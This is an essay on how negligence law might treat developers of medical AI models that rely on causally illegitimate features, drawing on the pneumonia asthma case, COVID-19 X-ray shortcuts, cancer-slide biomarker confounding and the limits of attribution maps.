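# The standard of care when deployed AI relies on causally illegitimate features

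## Being right for the wrong reason, and what negligence law asks

Machine-learning models make predictions from patterns in past data. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps to predict, whether it reflects how the world works or only how somebody collected the data and treated the people in it. A model can therefore score well in tests while using information that has no sound connection to the question its users ask. Hospitals, lenders and insurers use such models in decisions about people. When a decision injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the developer, the organisation that built or trained the model, should have looked for the bad pattern beforehand. The standard of care is the level of caution that the law requires of someone in the developer's position.

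### The pneumonia model

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults whom 78 American hospitals had treated in 1987 and 1988. The researchers built the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The database held 46 features (pieces of information a model can use as input) for each patient, including age, blood tests, chest X-ray findings and any history of asthma. About 11% of the patients died.

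*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project whose most accurate models were neural networks, with weights no doctor could read. A less accurate method produced if-then rules, and one of these gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The rule matched the records because hospitals usually put asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight into intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Their risk is much higher if they are not admitted. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients whom intensive care had been keeping alive.

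The researchers dropped the neural networks. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or leaving out the asthma feature. They worried more about other patterns the networks might have learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear low-risk in the data. The researchers instead used logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature one visible weight. Its weight for asthma also lowered the predicted risk, but anyone could find that weight and change its sign.

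Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the same patients with a model that people could read and that gave up no accuracy. It is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, GA2M for short, and it computes the risk as a sum:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ sets the baseline, each fⱼ is a curve of any shape for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The pneumonia model had 56 of these terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs. Positive values raise the predicted risk and negative values lower it; an increase of one multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Nothing else enters the prediction, so a reader can see the whole model by going through the 56 graphs.

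The asthma graph had the effect backwards, with asthma lowering the predicted risk. The graphs also revealed two suspect effects that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. Because every term averages zero over the training patients, Caruana and colleagues could delete the asthma term without changing the model's average prediction, or an expert could redraw its graph so that asthma raised the risk. Neither repair is perfect. Deleting the asthma term leaves the chronic lung disease term in place, and some asthmatic patients will also be recorded as having chronic lung disease. An expert who redraws the graph has to guess how much asthma should raise the risk, because the database includes no asthmatic patients treated at home.

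The table gives each model's accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The last column is for a separate, much larger task, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
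|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

These scores do not reveal the asthma problem, because the test patients had come through the same hospitals and intensive-care units as the training patients. An asthma term with the wrong sign for admission decisions therefore had the right sign for predicting their outcomes. A person with medical knowledge had to read the terms to catch the error. Using a model that could be read this way did not reduce accuracy on the pneumonia data, whereas in the 1990s, when the readable choice was logistic regression, it had lowered AUC by about 0.02. Larger models take more work to check, though. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and instead of going through them all in print, Caruana and colleagues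 showed the six largest contributions to the prediction for each of three patients.

### Legitimate for one use, illegitimate for another

Asthma affects a pneumonia patient's risk of death in two ways. It weakens the lungs, which makes death more likely, but it also prompts doctors to order intensive care, which makes death less likely. The hospital records show only the combined effect, in which the protection outweighs the harm. As long as doctors go on treating asthmatic patients this way, the combined effect is a sound basis for forecasting, and a manager predicting how many inpatients will die next winter should count asthma as a favourable sign. But if the hospital uses the score to decide who gets a bed, it will send home asthmatic patients with low scores, who will still have weak lungs but will no longer get intensive care.

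The project's members knew of the general danger. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption on which their plan rested, that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, had already warned that the same database contained only inpatients and that any model built from it carried this assumption. Asthma is a case where the assumption fails, and anyone who asked how the records had come about could have suspected this without inspecting a model.

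Asthma in the admission model is a *causally illegitimate feature*, meaning that the model relies on it although domain knowledge gives no mechanism that would keep it informative in the intended use. To count as informative, a feature must predict in the direction in which the model uses it. Asthma still affects the risk of a patient at home, but it raises that risk, while the model treats it as lowering it. Legitimacy also depends on the use, so the same database column is legitimate for forecasting deaths but not for allocating beds.

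A *shortcut* is a causally illegitimate feature that is easy to learn and works on the training data but fails when conditions change. The standard example, repeated in Bell and Wang's *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (2024), is an image classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, because photographers find cows on grass and camels on sand. It fails on a cow in the desert. In the asthma case, deploying the model changes the conditions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) make a general point about automated decisions in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. They argue that an institution changes its policy once it acts on predictions, and that accuracy on past cases does not show that anyone will fare better under the new policy.

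A legitimate feature need not be a cause of the outcome. In the GA2M, a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the risk score. The fever itself need not kill anyone, but a serious infection causes both the fever and the danger, whether the patient is at home or in hospital, so fever is a fair guide to admission. In Bell and Wang's clearer example, the phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model that predicted tidal range from brightness might do fairly well, although neither affects the other.

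One column can also mix sound and unsound information. High blood urea nitrogen may indicate kidney damage or heart failure, both good medical reasons for concern. But the database recorded a zero both for a normal result and for a test that nobody had ordered, and the GA2M lowered the risk for those zeros. Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors skip the test when a patient looks healthy. If so, the zero partly reflects a doctor's impression, and that part stays informative only while doctors keep the same ordering habits.

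### Who decides that a correlation is spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal but arises by chance or from a third variable. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word this way. Bell and Wang collected 200 papers, analysed 65 in depth, and found four other meanings in use: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. They argue that the label depends more on what a developer or user expects of the model than on the data.

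The asthma pattern is spurious in some of these senses but not in others. Asthma is plainly relevant to pneumonia, and the pattern generalises, at least among people already in hospital. Medical Xpress' *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017) gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.41 for death in hospital among American inpatients with asthma and an infection, and *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found a ratio of 0.73 for those in hospital. But the pattern fails on human-likeness, since a doctor would treat asthma as raising the risk, and it fails badly on harm. A legal duty to remove "spurious" features would mean little until someone said which of these senses applies.

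Domain knowledge can also be unsettled. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for intensive-care admission, and none of the 46 features records treatment, so their explanation that intensive care lowered asthmatic patients' risk rests on what clinicians know about practice. A rival explanation is biological. The American study, *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*, started from the hypothesis that the inflammatory activity typical of asthma might protect against sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection. Another study, *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, examined people with severe sepsis who were all in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, against 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Access to intensive care cannot explain that gap by itself,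 although doctors may admit asthmatic patients earlier in their illness. If asthma does protect, some of the lower risk would remain even for patients treated at home. But these studies do not show what happens to asthmatic pneumonia patients whom a hospital turns away, and a developer without that evidence should not lower their risk scores.

### Present, encoded, relied on

A cue is present in the data when knowing it helps predict the answer, whether or not anyone has trained a model. A cue is encoded in a model when someone can recover it from the model's internal values, for example by training a small second model to tell asthmatic patients from others using only those values. The first model could encode that information without using it. A model *relies* on a cue when it uses the cue to produce its output, and the evidence for this is that the output changes when someone changes the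 cue.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a toy example in which a network did not rely on a feature that predicted the class. Their images were five pixels by five and fell into two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differed in colour from one another; in the other, neither was true. Either cue was enough to sort the images. The network relied on the corners every time they restarted training, and switched to the top row only when they penalised use of the corners during training. In another experiment, they combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements from a breast-cancer dataset, so that both sets indicated the correct class. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test data, and 81% when they removed the four iris measurements. The drop is good evidence that the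 network relied on the iris measurements, though some of it may have come from giving the network inputs unlike any in its training data.

Caruana and colleagues report no such test of the 1990s neural networks. They reason that, since the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". This was a sensible guess and reason enough for caution, but they inferred what the networks had learned from what was in the data, and the toy images show how such an inference can go wrong. Readable models also need some care. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or dropping a feature and retraining would change some of the other graphs, because correlated features share the credit for a prediction.

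### Negligence in outline

Negligence is the branch of private law under which a person can claim compensation for harm that someone else's carelessness has caused. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, the claimant has to prove four elements:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care.
- **Breach:** the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care.
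- **Causation:** the breach brought about the harm.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

Suppose a hospital had used the unrepaired pneumonia model and sent an asthmatic woman home because of a low risk score, and she had died there. The damage and the hospital's duty of care would be clear. The developer's duty would be less clear, because the developer never dealt with her and a doctor could have overruled the score. Breach depends on what a careful developer would have done before release, and courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and gravity of the harm. To prove causation, her family would have to show that the missing check would probably have exposed the asthma term, that the developer would then have repaired it, and that the doctors would have admitted her on the corrected score. If asthma was in the data but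 the model did not rely on it in scoring her, the missing check did her no harm. The actual project never used its neural networks on patients, so they injured nobody, and carelessness without damage gives no claim in negligence.

The ordinary standard of care is that of a reasonable person in the defendant's circumstances. Industry custom counts as evidence, but a court may find that a whole industry has been careless. Courts instead compare professionals such as doctors with competent members of their own profession, and in medical cases accepted practice has traditionally come close to deciding the matter. If hardly any AI developers inspect the reasons behind a model's outputs, a court applying the professional standard would tend to excuse a developer who did not, while under the ordinary standard a judge or jury could still find that inspection was inexpensive and the danger obvious.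 American courts have mostly declined to treat programmers as professionals in this sense.

Product liability concerns the product rather than the seller's conduct. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but in the strict form of the rule she need not show that anyone was careless. A developer who had read every term of the pneumonia model and overlooked the asthma graph despite all reasonable care could therefore win a negligence case but lose a product liability case. The two bodies of law are similar for design defects, where many American courts ask whether the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. The GA2M with its asthma term corrected would be such an alternative. Courts have long disagreed on whether software is a product.

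### Reasons or results

There are good arguments for requiring a developer to check only a model's results, not its reasons. Wrong outputs harm patients regardless of what produced them. Judges can compare error rates more easily than causal explanations, and nobody can verify every reason behind a large neural network's outputs. Medicine also accepts drugs on the basis of trials, even when no one fully understands how the drugs work.

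It is hard to decide which results to ask for. Testing accuracy on held-out records did not expose the asthma rule. External validation, which tests a model on data from places or periods that supplied none of its training data, would probably have missed it too, because the same pattern often turns up among inpatients elsewhere. Error rates also don't show which model has the better reasons. In the comparison by Cooper and colleagues, all eight models came within one percentage point of each other. Only the results that follow once doctors act on the scores could expose the rule. Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial that would randomly assign which doctors received the model's advice and measure deaths and serious illness among their patients. Those are the right outcomes to measure, but such a trial finds a lethal rule through the patients it harms, and if asthmatic patients are few,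 the overall figures could improve while theirs got worse.

Another route is to model the treatment decision directly. Prediction under intervention estimates a patient's risk under each treatment a doctor might choose, and *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) offers practical methods for cases with many possible treatments and repeated assessments. It also calls for careful validation of the assumptions behind such models. Those assumptions are causal, so a developer who takes this route is again checking the reasons behind a prediction.

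Caruana (2017), in slides for a talk on transparent machine learning, imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95 and said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. Much published work does not report even the weaker check of independent external validation. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images and could confirm such validation in 173 (24.5%). These are research studies, not commercial products. Still, a court that required only results from a second hospital would be asking for more than most of them report. If a court required developers to examine the reasons for a model's predictions, it would have to say how far they must search and at what expense.

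## Chest X-ray and cancer-slide models that read the wrong signs

Doctors could check the pneumonia model because it had 46 named inputs. A chest X-ray reduced to 320 by 320 pixels gives a neural network 102,400 inputs, none of which means anything to a doctor on its own, so there is no equivalent of the asthma term to find and delete. Developers have to run experiments to find out what an image model relies on, and researchers have run many on models that read chest X-rays and microscope slides of tumours.

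### COVID-19 detectors and their two piles of X-rays

In 2020 researchers published many neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested whether such networks recognised the disease in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in Nature Machine Intelligence, 2021). Developers had mostly released instructions for building their models and not the trained models, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The team therefore built a representative network from the published instructions, varied the details and audited hundreds of versions.

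The problem began with the training data, because developers commonly took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this approach. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers, and their negative images came from a collection of 112,120 taken at one American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, therefore perfectly separated the COVID-19 images from the others.

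The networks did very well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research group, also did well on their own data and badly on the other set. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained when a Spanish patient was counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the image. This made it unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

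*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three of the original detectors, DarkCovidNet, CoroNet and COVIDNet. All three had an AUC above 0.93 for every class on the test set that came with their training data. Their performance dropped clearly on outside images, and they could not distinguish the classes on images from a working hospital.

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues first applied an attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Their maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows drawn on the image, the left and right markers, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these other features to assess COVID-19.

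Next they trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the borders. The COVID-19 detectors usually assigned the redrawn image to the opposite class.

The most direct evidence that the model relied on side markers and shoulder position came from editing the X-rays by hand. The researchers swapped only the side markers between a COVID-negative and a COVID-positive image. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker had, and none lowered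 the positive image's score by as much. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. Half of that performance was lost at the outside hospitals, and they suspected that part of the rest came from shortcuts that also work elsewhere. Networks can detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front, in images from hospitals not used in training. If either is associated with COVID-19 at both the training and outside hospitals, using it will raise the network's score on an outside test.

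### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

The danger was already in print before the pandemic. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They found that a network could identify the hospital system from the image. That matters when pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, because the hospital then predicts the diagnosis. Their preliminary version, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives these AUCs:

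| Hospitals that supplied the training images | Test at the same hospitals | Test elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

In three of the five outside tests, the score was significantly lower than on images from the hospitals used for training. This internal score was most misleading for the model trained on pooled images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues compared that model with a rule that ignored the lungs and gave every patient the average pneumonia rate of their hospital. The rule reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. Within either hospital it would score exactly 0.5, since every patient there gets the same number.

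The combined model was still the best of the three at Indiana, so training on a second hospital did help. But a developer who saw only the 0.931 would have badly overestimated how well it detected pneumonia. The comparison that reveals the problem requires only a few lines of code and no new patients.

### What outside hospitals still miss

Models still transfer poorly between hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several network designs on large public X-ray collections and tested each trained network on the other collections. All the designs did well on the collection they were trained on and consistently worse on the others, and the dataset mattered more than the design. One network trained on NIH images detected only about one in a thousand of the positive cases in another collection (a sensitivity of 0.001).

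Detectors can transfer to new data, though. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports one with an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own source and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. It kept the same decision threshold throughout. Its scores are far below those the early detectors achieved on data from their own sources, and it missed about half of the infected patients, but a hospital could at least have known in advance how well it would perform.

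A model can pass external validation on AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, and still miss almost every case of a disease at the new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For one network, the average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and in Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the labels there were cleaner. Yet the same network detected only 0.8% of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at Stanford, against 42.4% at the NIH. It still ranked the Stanford patients in a sensible order, but nearly all those with oedema scored below the cut-off that had worked at the NIH.

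Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by putting a tube called a chest drain into the chest, so patients with drains tend to have a pneumothorax wherever they are treated. A model that detects drains will score well at any hospital, but it is of little use to patients whose collapsed lung has not yet been diagnosed. Subgroup testing can expose this. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.940 on patients with drains and 0.770 on patients without.

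Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same fault in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on X-rays and medical text. They froze its image network and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. The final probe detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.840 in patients with drains and 0.812 in those without, a much smaller gap. The probes' confidence differed between the two groups only in the later layers. The same pattern had appeared in previous experiments where researchers added a small local mark to the images. Cues spread across the whole image, such as noise from a particular scanner, had shown up in earlier layers.

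Pedersen and colleagues interpret these patterns as signs of shortcut learning, but the evidence for MedCLIP is weak. Another network had generated the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax. When the researchers checked five of the images, they found drains in three labelled "no drain". In the scanner comparison, the test images from one scanner included only four patients with pneumothorax. The researchers also found an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases. Subgroup tests depend on accurate records of who belongs to each subgroup, so the measured gap of 0.028 could be larger or smaller than the true gap.

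### Reading a mutation from its companions

Cancer specialists choose some drugs based on a tumour's biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene. Finding these usually requires a molecular test. Pathologists already examine stained slices of the tumour on microscope slides, so a model that could detect biomarkers from these slides would save time and money. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* reviews 110 studies of such models in cancers of the digestive system alone, and concludes that ordinary slides contain molecular information.

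Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, asked which information the models extract. They used data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, a total that The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) gives. Their method had five steps:

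1. In each group of patients, measure which biomarkers occur together, or exclude each other, more often than chance would produce.
2. Train models of several designs to predict a biomarker from the slide.
3. Divide the test patients by a second trait linked to that biomarker, such as another mutation or the tumour's grade (how abnormal its cells look), and compute the AUC within each group.
4. Use random reshuffling to see how large a difference chance alone would give.
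5. Compare the model with a prediction from the pathologist's grade and nothing else.

An invented example shows why the third step works. Mutations in the BRAF gene matter for treatment, and in colorectal cancer they often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the tumour cannot repair its DNA properly. Suppose that 50 of 100 tumours with MSI have a BRAF mutation, and 5 of 100 tumours without MSI do. A model that detects only MSI will predict the mutation with an AUC of 0.78 across all 200 patients, but 0.5, no better than chance, within each group. A model that detects the mutation would keep most of its accuracy in both groups.

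The real models fell between these extremes. Accuracy for BRAF dropped substantially when Dawood and colleagues separated patients by MSI status, and accuracy for MSI dropped when they separated them by BRAF. Their replies to reviewers, in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, give figures for other biomarkers. One model for TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer had an AUC of 0.83 over all patients and 0.77 among those with high-grade tumours. In patients from a different collection, the AUCs were 0.61 and 0.53. For a model of the oestrogen receptor in breast cancer, the AUC fell from 0.85 over all patients to 0.66 among those with grade 1 tumours. That analysis included only White patients, to rule out one demographic explanation.

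Another TP53 model scored 0.70 on high-grade tumours in the collection that supplied its training data, but 0.36, which is worse than guessing, on high-grade tumours in the outside collection. Dawood and colleagues attribute the fall to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in the first collection and less frequent in the second.

A drop in performance within a subgroup does not by itself prove that a model reads the wrong signs. The true signs of a mutation may be fainter in low-grade tumours, and scores from small groups are noisy. One reviewer objected that differences between patient populations could explain the results as well as any fault in the models, and another asked whether better designs would avoid the problem. Dawood and colleagues responded by adding models built on TITAN, a large network pretrained on 330,000 slides, including some that predicted all the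 biomarkers at once. The drops persisted, so a quirk of one design is unlikely to explain them. The case would be stronger if anyone had edited the suspected cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers, but it is hard to alter the image of a tumour so that it loses the signs of MSI and keeps those of a BRAF mutation.

The headline scores also overstate the models' benefit. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that the models reached just over 80% on some predictions, against about 75% for tumour grade alone. Pathologists already record the grade, so a buyer of such a model would gain about five percentage points.

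Dawood and colleagues accept the tools for triage (deciding which patients to test first), for research, and for places with few laboratory resources, provided that a molecular test confirms any result that will guide treatment. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, whether the feature is legitimate depends on how it is used. The link between MSI and BRAF has a biological basis, so it is reasonable to use it to choose whom to test first, but not to choose a drug. Doctors use immunotherapy for tumours with MSI and drugs that block the BRAF protein for tumours with the common BRAF mutation, so a model that confuses the two could lead to the wrong treatment.

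### The hospital's signature on a slide

Laboratories stain tissue with slightly different dyes and photograph it with different scanners, and these differences leave traces of the hospital in the slide image, as the markers did in the X-rays. Developers of pathology tools increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network, pretrained on many slides, that turns each image into a list of numbers for other models to use. If those numbers contain information about the hospital, every tool built on them can learn to use it.

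*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of these models and found that their numerical outputs predicted the hospital more accurately than they predicted the cancer type. When a classifier built on them misidentified the cancer, it tended to confuse the image with images of other cancers from the same hospital.

PathoROB, a later and larger benchmark, finds each image's nearest neighbours in the model's internal space and measures how far they share its biology rather than just its source. The test material consists of three datasets with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues, who built PathoROB, scored 20 foundation models between 0.463 and 0.877 and found none fully robust. Models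 with more training data tended to do better. Standardising the colours and statistically correcting for the hospital did not eliminate the loss of accuracy at other centres.

In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised the index score of every model tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, and most ended up near 0.9. The index measures what a model encodes, but a tool built on the model may not use all of that information. The pattern of errors in the ten-model study is better evidence that some tools rely on the wrong signs.

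### How far to trust a heat map

Several lines of research have weakened the impression that attribution maps directly show what a model used. That impression is why the maps appeal to developers and regulators. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. This should completely change a map of what the network had learned, but some popular methods still produced nearly the same map, which mostly traced the edges of objects. Other methods passed the test, including Grad-CAM, which medical researchers often use.

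A method can pass that check and still be bad at finding faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on cues planted in the images. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a planted cue when the network did not rely on it. A developer using these methods could overlook a real shortcut, or spend money removing a cue that the network did not use.

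Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that some attribution methods, including the widely used SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a reasonably flexible model's output would respond to a change in a feature. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an image add up to the difference between the model's output for that image and its output for a reference image. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

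A model with a single input shows the difficulty. Suppose its output is 0 at the reference value and 1 at the patient's value. Completeness then requires the input's score to be 1, whether the output is rising, falling or flat around the patient's value. Changing the input and running the model again would show how the output responds, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct tests of this kind. DeGrave and colleagues used an extension of integrated gradients for their heat maps, so the theorem is a reason to discount the maps taken alone, but it does not weaken the evidence from the marker swap.

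The recent test at Stanford and Hanoi asked a practical question: does a sensible-looking map mean that a diagnosis is right? For every finding, Chapagai and colleagues measured how far the map concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the attribution that falls on the chest) ÷ (share of the image that the chest occupies)

An evenly spread map gives E = 1. If models went wrong by using markers and borders, wrong findings should have a lower E, but at the NIH they did not. There, E separated the right and wrong findings of the researchers' convolutional network, the same design that DeGrave and colleagues had used, with an AUC of 0.484, which is no better than chance. The network's own confidence had an AUC of 0.646. In Hanoi, E was somewhat predictive of errors (0.618, against 0.685 for confidence), but in the opposite direction from the slight relationship that the researchers' error detector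 had learned at the NIH, so adding E made the detector worse. The gain from adding E could not have exceeded 0.011 at any hospital.

They attribute most confident false alarms to something in the chest that resembles disease. This also limits what the experiment can show about shortcuts, because a drain lies inside the chest and a network that relied on drains could have a high E. Chapagai and colleagues were trying to catch individual mistakes, whereas DeGrave and colleagues used their maps to identify possible shortcuts, then tested them by editing images. The newer results are strong evidence against showing a doctor a heat map as reassurance, but much weaker evidence against using maps as a source of ideas in the laboratory.

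In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) try to make attribution maps more systematic. They divide each image into regions and rank the regions by attribution for three models: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected cue, such as the patient's sex. They then test whether the audited model's ranking resembles the cue predictor's in ways the balanced model's ranking does not explain.

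To test the ranking method, researchers built a chest X-ray training set in which nearly all the women had fluid around the lungs and nearly all the men did not. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 and fell towards zero as the researchers balanced the data. A probe could not distinguish the biased model from a balanced one. It recovered the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the biased model and 0.909 from the balanced one, although only the biased model had done badly on patients who broke the pattern. The ranking method addresses the complaint that people read maps one at a time and see what they expect. However, it still requires someone to identify the suspected feature, and enough data to train a balanced model for comparison.

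### What each check needs and what it costs

| Check | What the developer needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Labelled cases from hospitals that supplied no training data | Shortcuts that work everywhere; bad thresholds, if the developer reports only AUC |
| Subgroup testing | A suspected cue, accurate records of it, and enough patients in each group | Cues that nobody recorded |
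| Altering the cue | A suspected cue and a way to change it alone | Cues spread through the image or bound up with the disease |
| Attribution maps | The trained model and an expert to read the maps | Cues that people cannot see or do not expect |

Only external validation can reveal a problem when the developer doesn't already suspect a particular feature. The other checks explain the problems it finds, or detect reliance on a suspected feature that it misses. A developer who used only one of these checks would have missed at least one of the faults described here.

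The easiest check on the COVID-19 detectors was to list where the positive and negative images came from before training. The list would have shown that the two classes never shared a source. DeGrave and colleagues also averaged the images in each collection and found visible differences in the markers and borders. Software can do part of this checking. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks that look only for differences in contrast or sharpness between the classes. In the published results, one of these networks scored close to chance on a clean dataset, between 0.49 and 0.56, and separated the classes perfectly when a shortcut was planted.

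The later checks were not expensive either. Training one of the audited networks took about five hours on a single gaming graphics card, and the generative networks took about a week each. Swapping a marker takes an image editor and a second run of the model. The outside X-rays were free to download, though a commercial developer would also have to pay for labelled cases from the hospitals that would use its product.

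Testing the cancer models on subgroups required no new model or slides, because the research collections already recorded grade and other mutations. Finding enough patients is harder. Dawood and colleagues point out that a dataset covering every combination of biomarkers would be difficult to assemble. A court could reasonably expect a developer to test the strongest known associations, such as BRAF with MSI, but not every pair of genes.

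Negligence also depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the danger. In 2018, Zech and colleagues published a warning in a major medical journal about the same kind of image that COVID-19 developers were using in 2020. A developer who sold a detector trained on two separate collections of X-rays would have had trouble arguing that the risk was unknown. It would have been easier to argue that the developer had followed custom, since so many others had assembled their data the same way.

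### Which of these models reached patients

Most of the models in these studies were not deployed in patient care. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme. DeGrave and colleagues audited networks they had built to copy models that the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) described as potential tools. Dawood and colleagues also tested research models, and they advise against using current cancer-slide models in place of molecular tests. Foundation models are components, so their effect on patients depends on what developers build with them.

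At least one COVID-19 detector was used in hospitals. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (2021) followed an X-ray tool across 12 American hospitals, after its developers had validated it at two outside universities. Its AUC in live use was about 0.70 and stayed near that level over the following months. That is well below what the early detectors scored on their own test images, but the figure does not show whether the tool relied on shortcuts or just faced a harder task. A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors' own suspicions is a clearer example of a faulty model in routine use, though it used hospital records rather than images.

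## Training a model to ignore a known false cue

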